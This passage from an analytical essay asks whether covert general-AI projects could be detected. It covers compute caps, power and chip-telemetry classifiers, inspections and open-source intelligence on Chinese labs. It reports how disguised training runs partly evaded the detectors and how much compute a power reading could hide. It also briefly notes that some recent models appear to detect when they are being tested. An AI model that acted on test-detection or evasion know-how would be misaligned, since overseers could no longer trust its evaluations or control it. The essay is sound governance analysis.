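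Barnett then asked which of these discoveries researchers could still have made if governments had limited their compute. With a cap of eight H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, they could still have made about half. He got about the same result for a cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of work.

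The study probably understates how much hardware the discoveries took. Researchers seldom publish their failed experiments, and Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each technique, leaving out the work it built on and any later tests at larger scale. He also had no access to what companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop privately, which may take more hardware. But the researchers he studied had little reason to limit their hardware use. Under a cap, they could have run their chips for longer or stopped unpromising experiments sooner.

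### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett counts each innovation once, regardless of how much it improved training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the size of the improvements. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

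Most of the changes each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made it 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The team estimated from other publications that techniques it had not tested would contribute less than another factor of ten. So a decade of progress made small training runs less than 100 times as efficient.

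Most of the other gains seem to appear only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extended these curves to the scale of 2023 and could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for deciding how much data a model of a given size should get. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation and the exact figures could easily be wrong. The direction seems more reliable, because the gap between the two designs was already widening in their own runs.

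The transformer took little computing power to discover, but it became far more valuable on large clusters. A covert team in the office building could make a discovery of similar importance and still need a much larger site to get most of the benefit. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. A team therefore has to test its ideas on more chips to learn which ones are good, which makes the team easier to detect.

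Byrnes would not accept this answer, because he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that the relation between compute and performance in today's models is irrelevant to a very different algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues studied only language models, so their results can't prove him wrong. But the results suggest some caution, because the transformer was also a new design with a new relation between compute and performance, and it benefited from scale.

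A long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* raises an objection that matters more to an intelligence service. The commenter argues that somebody will run an inefficient version of brain-like AI on a very large cluster before anyone has an efficient one. The commenter expects that, more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence, a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If so, brain-like general AI would first appear at a large site, and other states would have some warning before the small, hidden version arrived. Byrnes had already answered a similar objection in 2023. He wrote that far more experiments take place on small clusters than on large ones, and that a university group or start-up that found the right algorithm might first try to reach human level with whatever it had.

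The commenter also estimates from the record of Go programs that going from skilled human play to play far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If general AI behaved similarly, the 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked example would grow to between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, approaching the size of Grok 4's training run. A service that fears only an AI well ahead of anything on the market might then have a large site to look for after all. However, Go is a narrow game, so the estimate is weak evidence about general AI.

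The cortex may also hold no undiscovered trick. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* notes that several recent designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and takes this as a sign that most of the gains come from scale. Nobody has demonstrated brain-like general AI on any amount of hardware. Byrnes himself says that the many theories of the cortex contradict one another, that simulations based on them are "unimpressive toy models", and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm. His claim that language models are the wrong approach has also become harder to defend since June 2025, as commercial models have taken on research mathematics. They have still not met his own test of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

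### A lawful laboratory with the same profile

At least one company has openly set out to do what the hidden group in the office building might be doing. *Flapping Airplanes*, a page by Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes a research laboratory founded in 2025 to work on "solving the data efficiency problem", or getting models to learn more from less data. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with two of the founders, reports that the laboratory was two months old, had 11 people, and was leaving customers and revenue for later so it could concentrate on research.

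Bellan, Korosec and colleagues (2026), in *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'*, a TechCrunch podcast, describe the laboratory's aim as making models learn like humans instead of taking in the whole internet. Sequoia's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* promises its researchers independence and long time horizons, as in a doctoral programme. GV, another investor, predicts in *Better Wings* that the next leap in AI "won't come from a bigger cluster". The laboratory also keeps its specific research directions private, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*, but NeuronFeed is a start-up directory and not a strong source.

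An observer across the street would therefore see about a dozen researchers with plenty of money, no customers and little to say about their methods. That closely matches the profile of the suspicious tenant, and in this case the aim really is human-level AI. The main difference is that the founders and investors have said so publicly. If an intelligence service treated the profile as evidence of a covert effort, it would flag this laboratory and others like it, and would learn only what it could have read in the business press.

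An interest in the brain also doesn't mean that a group will stay small. If the laboratory spent all of its $180 million on chips and their housing, it could buy about 3,400 chips at the cost per chip implied by the earlier estimate of nearly $8 billion for a 145,000-chip site. TBPN Digest also reports that Aidan Smith, one of the founders, cites the human brain to support his suspicion that models which need less data may be no cheaper to run and could even be larger than today's. A model that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less compute, though people who argue from the brain often assume that it does.

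### Early research and finished systems

A covert effort could probably carry out early research without being detected through its hardware. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as those behind half of Barnett's innovations, though he did not study the question in detail. Even a visitor with full access might not recognise what the researchers had. Byrnes expects the algorithms behind general AI to look like a minor academic speciality until very shortly before they succeed. He thinks the step from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take two years or less. He also expects much of the groundwork to appear in public papers about toy models, where a rival government could read it.

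The evidence for an undetectable finished system is much weaker. A small group could train one in secret only if an unknown algorithm exists, the brain's computation is near or below the middle of Carlsmith's range, and the system can learn from experience that is sped up or split among many copies. The group would also have to succeed before somebody with a large cluster does so by a less efficient route. Any of these could be true, but nobody has demonstrated any of them. Byrnes himself guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, and reckons that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect today's language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence instead.

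A finished system could be hard to find even if it was trained at a large site. Training normally takes far more compute than running one copy of the result, so a government could train a model on a visible cluster and then run it somewhere much smaller. Byrnes also expects that trained models would leak sooner or later. The training run would then be the best opportunity to detect the project, and an intelligence service that missed it might not be able to find the project later from hardware alone.

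Early research may become somewhat easier to detect. Barnett finds that the hardware used to develop new techniques has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year, while computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3. If that growth continued until 2028, the typical discovery would take about 1,000 H100s, which draw roughly 1.4 megawatts. This would rule out many university laboratories and probably the office building, but it would still leave a covert team among many ordinary companies.

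## The view that meters and inspections could separate them

An inspector inside the office building could learn far more than an observer across the street. She could clamp a meter around the power cable, read the sensors built into the 300 chips, copy the logs and question the dozen researchers. That access might let her measure some of the differences between a covert effort and ordinary work.

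Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident that a rival was following rules on large-scale AI. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to check compliance with restrictions on research, but thinks many methods are worth developing. The treaties they have in mind would require owners of known data centres to let in inspectors or their equipment.

### What states would have to allow

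Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the state is doing no undeclared large-scale computing, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so careful monitoring of declared sites is worth little if hidden ones are easy to run.

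They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient alone. Three rely on equipment. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip has run. Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, could copy the traffic and compare it with the declared work. Analogue sensors such as power meters could measure how hard the chips are working, while inspectors repeat part of the declared work on computers they trust. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

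Features built into the chips could give the most detailed picture, but inspectors would have to trust the chipmaker, and owners might need to replace insecure chips. Taps and sensors could go onto existing chips. Methods that rely on people are almost ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. They still expect states to be able to get around the equipment until engineers have built much better versions and tried to break them. Their claims cover only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, not a smaller effort in an office building.

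Scher casts a wider net and lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for dealing with covert projects:

- whistleblowers
- intelligence gathering on organisations already considered risky
- intelligence gathering to find unknown ones
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- lie detection
- sting operations
- public warnings from national leaders that joining a secret project is a serious offence

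None of these eight requires measuring a chip, because someone has to find a building before putting a meter on it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. He suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He is more doubtful about lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

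Of the other 20 mechanisms, 12 are for organisations that have declared themselves, five are for chips that inspectors have already located, and three are meant to stop capable models and methods from spreading. Meters belong with the mechanisms for located chips. They might help show what a known building is used for, but Scher still regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

### Why training has a rhythm

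Training and inference use the same chips, but they use them in different patterns. A large training run repeats one cycle over and over:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compare its predictions with the right answers.
2. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors. This takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass.
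3. The chips exchange their results so that every copy of the model will change in the same way. They do little arithmetic while they wait for one another, and their power draw falls.
4. In the optimizer update, the chips change the parameters. Most of the time goes on moving numbers in and out of memory, so this step also tends to draw less power than the two passes.

The cycle then repeats with the next batch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of data-centre power, adapted from earlier work on electricity grids, in which the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Power is high for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, then drops by about 30 per cent. At a site like the 200-megawatt example described earlier, that would be a drop of tens of megawatts roughly every second. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

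Inference needs only the forward pass. When a chatbot serves the public, requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the software adds and removes them at every step. Power use still rises and falls, sometimes by more than in training, but not at regular intervals. Training also uses about three times as much energy per token (a fragment of text that a language model processes as a unit) than inference does.

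The beat is much weaker on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of one busy A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, by only about 0.4 per cent. The cluster in the office building is between that chip and a very large site in size, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

### Three tests of workload classification

Researchers published three tests in 2026, each with its measurements at a different distance from the chip.

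The closest measurements came from sensors inside the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They tested nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. They recorded 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation.

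They then built a random forest classifier, a program that sorts each recording into a category by having 400 decision trees vote. Given 30 seconds of readings, it correctly judged whether a chip was training in 98.2 per cent of cases. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training recordings and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. A 3 per cent false alarm rate becomes a serious problem across thousands of sites.

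The classifier also worked on chip models it had not been trained on. The researchers left each of the nine models out of the training data in turn, then tested the classifier on undisguised work run on that model. It scored 100 per cent on eight models and over 99 per cent on the other. However, they tested only Nvidia chips, with no more than eight in any run, and a rival might be using Huawei's.

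In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. Of their 930 five-second recordings, 680 were of 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying data and sitting idle.

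Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55 per cent. The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with a 256th as many readings, so very fast equipment was unnecessary. But the experiment used a single chip, and the researchers chose training settings that put at least one complete optimizer update in every five-second recording.

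A treaty is more likely to allow a meter where power enters a rack or a building. Kimpson and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulated data centre that gives 90 per cent of its power to one main job and the rest to eight small jobs that train models or fine-tune (adapt) existing ones. The aim is to tell whether the main job is training or, as the owner has declared, inference.

A real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so looking for a beat at one fixed frequency doesn't work well. One method, taken from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is relative to the typical strength at that moment. It then searches for the path through the pieces that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump between frequencies.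 A path scores well if it follows one strong beat that drifts slowly, but inference produces only scattered peaks.

The researchers set the alarm at a score that only 1 per cent of simulated inference recordings exceeded. The method detected 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised training runs, depending on how much the beat drifted. With moderate drift, the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected only 23 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so ordinary billing data would be far too coarse.

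These results are promising, but they come from a simulated data centre. Published measurements support the training half of the simulation, although companies do not publish readings from whole facilities. The researchers built the inference half from descriptions of how serving software works and have not checked it against measured power. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the method would raise more false alarms.

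The three tests also come from a small group of connected researchers. Mauricio Baker led the study of six layers and co-wrote the simulation, and Gabriel Kulp worked on both that study and the H200 experiment. Robi Rahman is at the same institute as Scher. To their credit, all three teams tried to defeat their own detectors.

### The effect of deliberate disguise

Deliberate disguise lowered detection in all three tests. The table shows the worst results for the detectors and what the disguises cost.

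| Test | Place of measurement | Main result | Hardest disguised cases | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | No figure given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% less training throughput |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Supply to a simulated site | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day | 93–267% more compute for the same result |

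The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the detectors had different tasks. The 43 per cent figure is for training hidden by someone who had studied an earlier version of the detector. In the same experiment, the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, which matters more for large models.

Longer monitoring makes disguised runs easier to detect. In the simulation, even a well-disguised run usually triggered the alarm slightly more often than inference would, and the evidence built up over many five-minute periods. After a day, the method had caught 87 per cent of runs that used the strongest disguise, with about one false alarm for every thousand days without a disguised run. Some runs would have escaped detection however long the meter stayed in place.

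The extra computing needed for disguise matters more to a large project than to a small one. An extra 93 per cent would raise the example run from 145,000 chips to about 280,000 if it still had to finish in 100 days, and the site would be even easier to see from above. The 256-chip run in the low-compute example would take 218 days instead of 113, which a patient government might accept. Both estimates depend on the percentage being the same at every scale. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a language model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a large one.

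A more basic problem is that all three detectors look for today's training cycle. Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to runs in which the chips work in step. Brain-like AI might learn continuously, with no separate backward pass or shared update, so it might not produce the pattern they detect. Nobody can test this without a working brain-like algorithm.

### How much computation a meter can account for

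To enforce a compute limit, inspectors would also need to know how much computation took place. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show that power is a poor measure of this if the owner is trying to mislead the inspector, even though every operation uses energy.

The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, where it stores them and the voltage it runs at. If an operation can use either one or two units of energy, a reading of 100 units could come from anywhere between 50 and 100 operations.

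The researchers define a quantity, β, as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do at full capacity in the declared number format. The uncertainty about energy contributes roughly

β ≈ h × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cheapest hidden cost,

plus a smaller term for cooling and other overheads. Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and each cost is the energy for one operation. Suppose that declared work takes up half the machine, that its operations cost between 1 and 1.4 units, and that a hidden operation costs at least 1 unit. Then β is about 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 1, or 0.2, so the reading could conceal work equal to a fifth of the machine's capacity. A separate limit applies because hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

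Using measurements from A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculate a worst case of 1.16. The value can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some number formats than in the declared one. The worst case combines conditions that might never occur together, but a deliberately deceptive schedule could still hide at least 0.41. A power meter alone therefore provides rather little information about the total.

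Inspectors do much better if they can repeat the declared work under known conditions. With the most favourable restrictions, β falls to 0.059. If that figure applied at the 145,000-chip site, the owner could still hide the work of about 8,600 chips. In the office building, the owner could hide the work of about 18. That is more than twice the eight H100s that sufficed for about half of the discoveries in Barnett's study, so even good accounting would leave room for early research.

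### Ordinary loads that look like training

A detector that looks for a regular beat can mistake other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three versions of their detector on five simulated loads that train nothing. One was inference with requests arriving in regular waves, one was a non-AI program repeating the same calculation, and one was a chip's power controller switching back and forth. The other two carried out parts of the training calculation without producing a trained model. Every version labelled each load as training at least 97 per cent of the time, although the researchers had set the false-alarm rate against ordinary inference at 1 per cent.

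The power controller is a source of confusion. On an A100, it produced a cycle every two to three seconds whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different cards are not synchronized. Their combined signal grows roughly with the square root of the number of cards, while the training signal grows in proportion to the number of cards. With 10,000 cards, the training signal would be 10,000 times as strong as on one card, and the controllers' signal only about 100 times as strong.

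Batch inference is probably the more common problem. A company running a finished model over a large store of material doesn't have to wait for customers, so its chips can process one full batch after another at a steady pace. A hospital might do this every night with the day's scans, and a drug company might do it with a million candidate molecules. Kimpson and colleagues say such work may have a cycle like that of training, though they did not measure this.

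Rahman and Tajdari found a related overlap inside the chip. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work, mostly inference with image and language models. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to follow how the readings change over time, as theirs does. But they say their data lacked some common workloads, including inference for many users at once, so the error rate in a busy commercial data centre could be higher than 3 per cent.

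Inspectors could reduce these errors by recording each site's harmless cycles in advance, much as gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the interference their instruments produce. Making the list would require access to the site, so an intelligence service working without permission would lack the list and, in most cases, the meter. Wasil and colleagues suggested that governments measure the grid with their own devices, but none of the three experiments tested a meter outside the site.

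### A bank, a hospital and a secret project

Suppose inspectors installed perfectly working equipment in four buildings: one where a bank is training a model to recognise stolen cards, one where a hospital is training a model to find tumours, one housing the trading firm, and one housing a government's secret general-AI project. The equipment would correctly give the same reading, "training", in all four.

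None of the three experiments tried to go further than that. Rahman and Tajdari put a small image classifier and language models with up to 70 billion parameters into the same category, because they only wanted to know whether a chip was training. Their own classifier doesn't use the absolute levels of power and memory use to separate training from inference, so that it works on different chips. Gargiulo and Kulp trained only language models. Kimpson and colleagues simulated only the rhythm, whose speed depends on the model size, the batch size, the network and the chips. A bank and a secret project could therefore have the same rhythm, and a single project's rhythm could change within a week.

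A better sensor might reveal somewhat more. Other researchers have worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. This method might distinguish the hospital's image model from a language model. It would be much less useful for the bank or the trading firm, which may use the same transformer design as a general-AI project but train it on different data.

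The limit is partly deliberate. Rahman and Tajdari count it as an advantage that their method needs no access to a model's parameters, its training data or the program's code. A cloud company could use it without reading its customers' secrets, and a state might accept it for the same reason. But without that access, inspectors can't learn what the training is for. Scher similarly thinks most research bans would be hard to enforce just by classifying what chips are doing.

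Workload classification can still expose a false statement. If the bank tells inspectors that it only runs a model bought from someone else, but the meter shows three months of training, the inspectors have good reason to ask questions. The explanation may well be innocent, such as a new fraud-detection team that nobody mentioned, but the mismatch is evidence of concealment that an observer without a meter would have missed. This check works only if the bank has declared what it runs, and without a treaty it probably hasn't.

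### What more access could show

The training data would still be the best clue to purpose, if inspectors could be sure it was real. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check. The bank would keep its code, its data and copies of the model saved at different points during training. Inspectors would choose a stretch of the run, repeat it on computers they trusted, and see whether they got the same result. If the results matched and the data were card payments, they could be fairly confident that the bank had trained a fraud model, at least in the part they repeated.

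This approach still needs tests that would catch code and data prepared specially to pass a partial rerun, and computers that both sides trust. Scher also thinks the existing methods for proving what data went into a model aren't ready for use. No bank would willingly show its customers' payments to foreign inspectors, so Baker and colleagues want software to do the analysis confidentially and report only whether the work complied with the rules.

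Inspectors would learn less about the bank from its code, because much the same program can train on payments or on the contents of the internet. Code would be more useful for identifying a group that was trying a new learning method. Scher proposes that an AI system read all the code at risky organisations and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to check that the system had reviewed everything and that nobody had manipulated it. Unless research were banned, a new algorithm would be weak evidence, because university laboratories publish new algorithms too.

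Inspectors could also test the finished model, which is the most direct check on generality. A declared fraud detector that can write software and answer questions about chemistry clearly has broader abilities than its stated purpose requires. Scher includes outside testing in his catalogue, mainly as a way to notice progress that declared research doesn't explain. However, the developer has to hand over the right model, and some recent models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. No current test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a narrow result wouldn't fully clear the owner.

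Records and interviews could help show what a model is for when the training data are ambiguous, as they would be if the trading firm trained on news and ordinary prose. Scher proposes that risky organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of what their chips have run, and hand over a selection on request. He points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing things down. Inspectors could then ask several researchers separately what the model was for and compare their answers with the notes. He also suggests placing full-time auditors in some organisations, as the nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

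With this access, inspectors could probably tell the bank from the secret project in most cases where both had to cooperate. The bank would have payment data, a model that could do little besides detect fraud, and years of paperwork about fraud. So access may be more useful for clearing innocent organisations than for finding guilty ones, and clearing them is valuable when nearly every suspect is innocent.

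The secret project or its government would refuse meters and inspections. Baker and colleagues note that under a treaty, inspectors could presume that a state that won't cooperate is breaking the rules, as they do with nuclear safeguards. Without a treaty, an intelligence service can't presume this. Banks would also refuse, to protect their customers, as would trading firms and defence ministries.

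## What papers, staff, purchases and secrecy reveal about aims

An intelligence service that can't get an inspector into a group's offices can still read what the group publishes, find out where its staff used to work, look for its purchases in public records, and try to meet one of its members. This evidence bears directly on whether the group wants general AI and whether it is hiding that aim, neither of which can be measured with a meter. Analysts who have used such evidence to study China found many organisations that want general AI, but these had generally said so themselves.

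### A watchboard for general AI

The fullest public attempt is the 2022 study by Hannas and colleagues. Their prototype warning system, or "watchboard", would alert analysts to new Chinese work on general AI, "as shown by overt expressions and other common measures". They were looking for declared work, so their project did not test whether analysts can find a covert effort, but a service looking for one would probably start from the same material.

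They built it because they saw little chance that China would let foreigners inspect its AI infrastructure, and because they argued that anyone tracking Chinese research has to read it in Chinese. They also wanted to prevent false alarms, and thought accurate data would make it harder for alarmed Americans to start a needless arms race. They cite the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s as a precedent and say something similar has nearly happened with AI at least once.

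The team began with a list of about 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. They added people who had spoken at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at China's brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors whose papers in Chinese journals matched certain keywords. Software would then regularly search this database, as well as the news and a large collection of scholarly papers, and people who read Chinese would judge the results. A permanent version would need about 11 staff. The team says China has run a similar operation against American technology since the 1950s, with a workforce of 100,000.

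The analysts and the software searched for items on three lists. The first has 31 general signs, such as larger budgets, new buildings, hires from abroad, "black" AI programmes and statements of intent. The second has 20 research topics, including virtual reality, quantum computing and machine learning aimed at general skills. The third has well over 100 keywords in English and Chinese. The lists include many things that ordinary organisations do every day.

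| Entry | List | Ordinary work that would match |
|---|---|---|
| Importation of specialists | General signs | A university hiring a professor from abroad |
| Explainability | Research topics | A bank working out why its model refused a loan |
| Transfer learning | Keywords | A hospital adapting an existing image model to its own scans |
| Active learning | Keywords | A drug company choosing which molecules to test next |
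| Anomaly detection | Keywords | A bank looking for stolen cards |
| Parameter | Keywords | Almost any paper on machine learning |
| Relative strength index (RSI) | Keywords | A trading firm studying share prices |

The last entry is probably a mistake. The relative strength index measures how sharply a share price has been rising or falling, and has nothing to do with general AI. But its abbreviation, RSI, also stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that keeps making itself better, which has its own entry on the list. A search for the stock-market measure would lead to the trading firm. The list also has at least one poor translation. "Architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, appears in Chinese with the word for buildings, so a search for that term would probably find papers about construction.

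The general signs have a different problem, because opposite behaviours can both count as signs. Analysts are supposed to notice organisations that announce an interest in general AI, and also researchers or lines of research that disappear, so a group can match the list either by talking about general AI or by ceasing to. Research on AI safety is also on the list, although a laboratory might do it for any model it sells.

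Hannas and colleagues call the lists a first attempt and say they are still trying to make them neither too wide nor too narrow. They also planned to have outside experts help weight the terms. A list that catches too much is a nuisance for a small team of linguists deciding what to read, but it would do more damage if a service treated each match as evidence against the organisation. Rare terms such as "seed AI" would raise fewer false alarms, but a covert group need not publish papers that contain them.

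### Xiamen and Wuhan

The team describes two early cases, one a success and the other a failure.

The success was Xiamen University, on China's south-east coast. From 2008 to 2011, Hugo de Garis, a well-known advocate of general AI (AGI), ran a project there with about 20 people to build an artificial brain. Seth Baum dropped Xiamen from his 2017 survey of AGI projects around the world and left it out of the update a few years later. Hannas and colleagues looked again in 2021 and found a revived AI institute with an unusually large number of permanent or potentially permanent posts. One of its professors had called a problem he worked on the "key to AGI", and the institute and the technology company Tencent had jointly announced that their line of research would lead to AGI too. Another AGI advocate, Ben Goertzel, was a visiting professor elsewhere in the university. Xiamen researchers had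 also written 190 papers with people at five organisations that had AGI programmes or were expected to have them, including 93 with Tencent.

Taken together, this is reasonable evidence that some people at Xiamen were interested in general AI, but much weaker evidence of a programme. The team admits it did not find a "hot" programme, though it thinks this hardly matters because the university was clearly moving towards one. The papers written with Tencent show only that the two organisations worked together, and they could be about anything from face recognition to advertising. The team also reports no comparison with a university that has no interest in general AI. Many large computer science departments have industry partners, new hires and a professor who speculates, so a comparison might have made Xiamen look ordinary.

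The team's mistake was to treat two large grants in Wuhan as outliers. In 2020 it compiled a table of grants from China's main science foundation for projects on AI and the brain. The table listed 118 grants for 2018 and 2019, averaging about $116,000. Two others, $10.2 million to map the cells of whole brains and $2.8 million to produce detailed images of the brain's connections, were so large that the team left them out of the totals. Together they came to almost as much as the other 118 combined, and both went to professors at the same university in Wuhan.

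In mid-2021 the team ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers they had published in Chinese journals in 2020. One school at Wuhan University came second, with 1,249 papers, and two more Wuhan universities were in the top 20. In May 2021 the city had opened a computing centre for AI, and Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The team had missed all of this, and afterwards asked whether they could have forecast Wuhan's rise earlier with the right data, methods and incentive.

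Perhaps they could, but the two grants would have been a poor basis for the forecast. They paid for optical imaging of brains and may well have had no other purpose. The platform came from a Beijing institute and Huawei, and the study does not connect it to the grants. The papers are doubtful evidence too. The school that published so many of them teaches information management, a field close to library science, and many of its papers may have had little to do with building general AI. The best evidence was the announcement itself, which anyone who read the local news could have found.

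Analysts who discard unusual figures may therefore miss the only sign that something has changed, but if they follow up every one, they will spend much of their time on harmless purchases, such as microscopes bought with generous funding.

### An open programme in one city

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), the team's follow-up study three years later, describes two institutes devoted to general AI in the same development zone in Wuhan. One planned to have 200 researchers, recruited in China and abroad. The other, set up under Peking University, was building a "large-scale social simulator", in which many simulated people interact so that officials can test policies and the AI can learn from a realistic environment. Both leaders of the Peking University institute had been professors in the United States, where American defence agencies had paid for some of their research.

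The two institutes described their aims openly on their websites and to reporters, and in October 2024 the second hosted a forum with "AGI" in its title. Even so, according to the 2025 report, the project had not attracted attention outside China.

The report gives better evidence of the institutes' aims than of what they could achieve. The AI computing centre had reached 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, by September 2024. If that is the peak rate for 16-bit numbers, the centre is equivalent to about 400 H100s, not many more than the office building has. At 40 per cent of peak, it would take about 99 years to match Grok 4's training run. The whole city expected to reach 75 times that capacity in 2025, though much of it serves scientists and ordinary businesses. The centre's small size matters less if general AI needs a different kind of learning, as the people in Wuhan believe,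 but nobody has shown that it does.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. An institute that says it is building general AI has revealed its ambition, but an intelligence service that fears being overtaken also needs to know whether the institute could succeed.

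### When researchers stop publishing

A covert effort would presumably not hold a public forum, so analysts might instead look for researchers who stop publishing. The best-known precedent comes from Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist. By the usual account, he searched Western journals in early 1942 for responses to his own work on nuclear fission and noticed that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and told Stalin in a letter. He was right, although Soviet spies in Britain had already reported much the same.

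Flyorov had several advantages that an analyst of AI lacks. Nuclear fission was a small field with a few famous researchers, most of whom had published often and would normally have continued. They had almost no commercial reason to stop, because nobody was selling anything based on fission. When they all stopped publishing at about the same time, military secrecy was by far the most likely explanation.

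AI companies routinely withhold technical details. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training data, and outsiders still have to estimate how much compute went into models such as Grok 4. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, gives companies a newer reason for secrecy. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of using this method to aggressively extract capabilities from advanced American models. A company worried about that will probably publish less about how its models work.

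The twelve researchers in the office building may therefore have stopped publishing because their employer told them to, as trading firms and drug companies do, or because their work failed. A line of research can fade for ordinary reasons. At Xiamen, for example, de Garis's project ended in 2011, and papers on its themes became scarcer for a time.

Silence would be more informative if it came from companies that usually release their work. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have regularly released models that anyone can download. If several of them stopped at once, and their best researchers also disappeared from conferences, an intelligence service would have good reason to investigate. But a company that wants to start charging for its best model would also stop releasing it. How much the silence should change an analyst's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which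 is how much more likely the silence is if there is a covert effort than if there isn't.

### A trading firm that changed its mind

DeepSeek is a good test of the assumption that trading firms are harmless. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese firm that had bought a large cluster of AI chips to help predict share prices. Before 2023, an analyst could have correctly classified that cluster as ordinary machine learning work. In 2023 the firm's founder, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek, which describes itself on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". Hannas and colleagues quote this statement as evidence that China is in a race for general AI.

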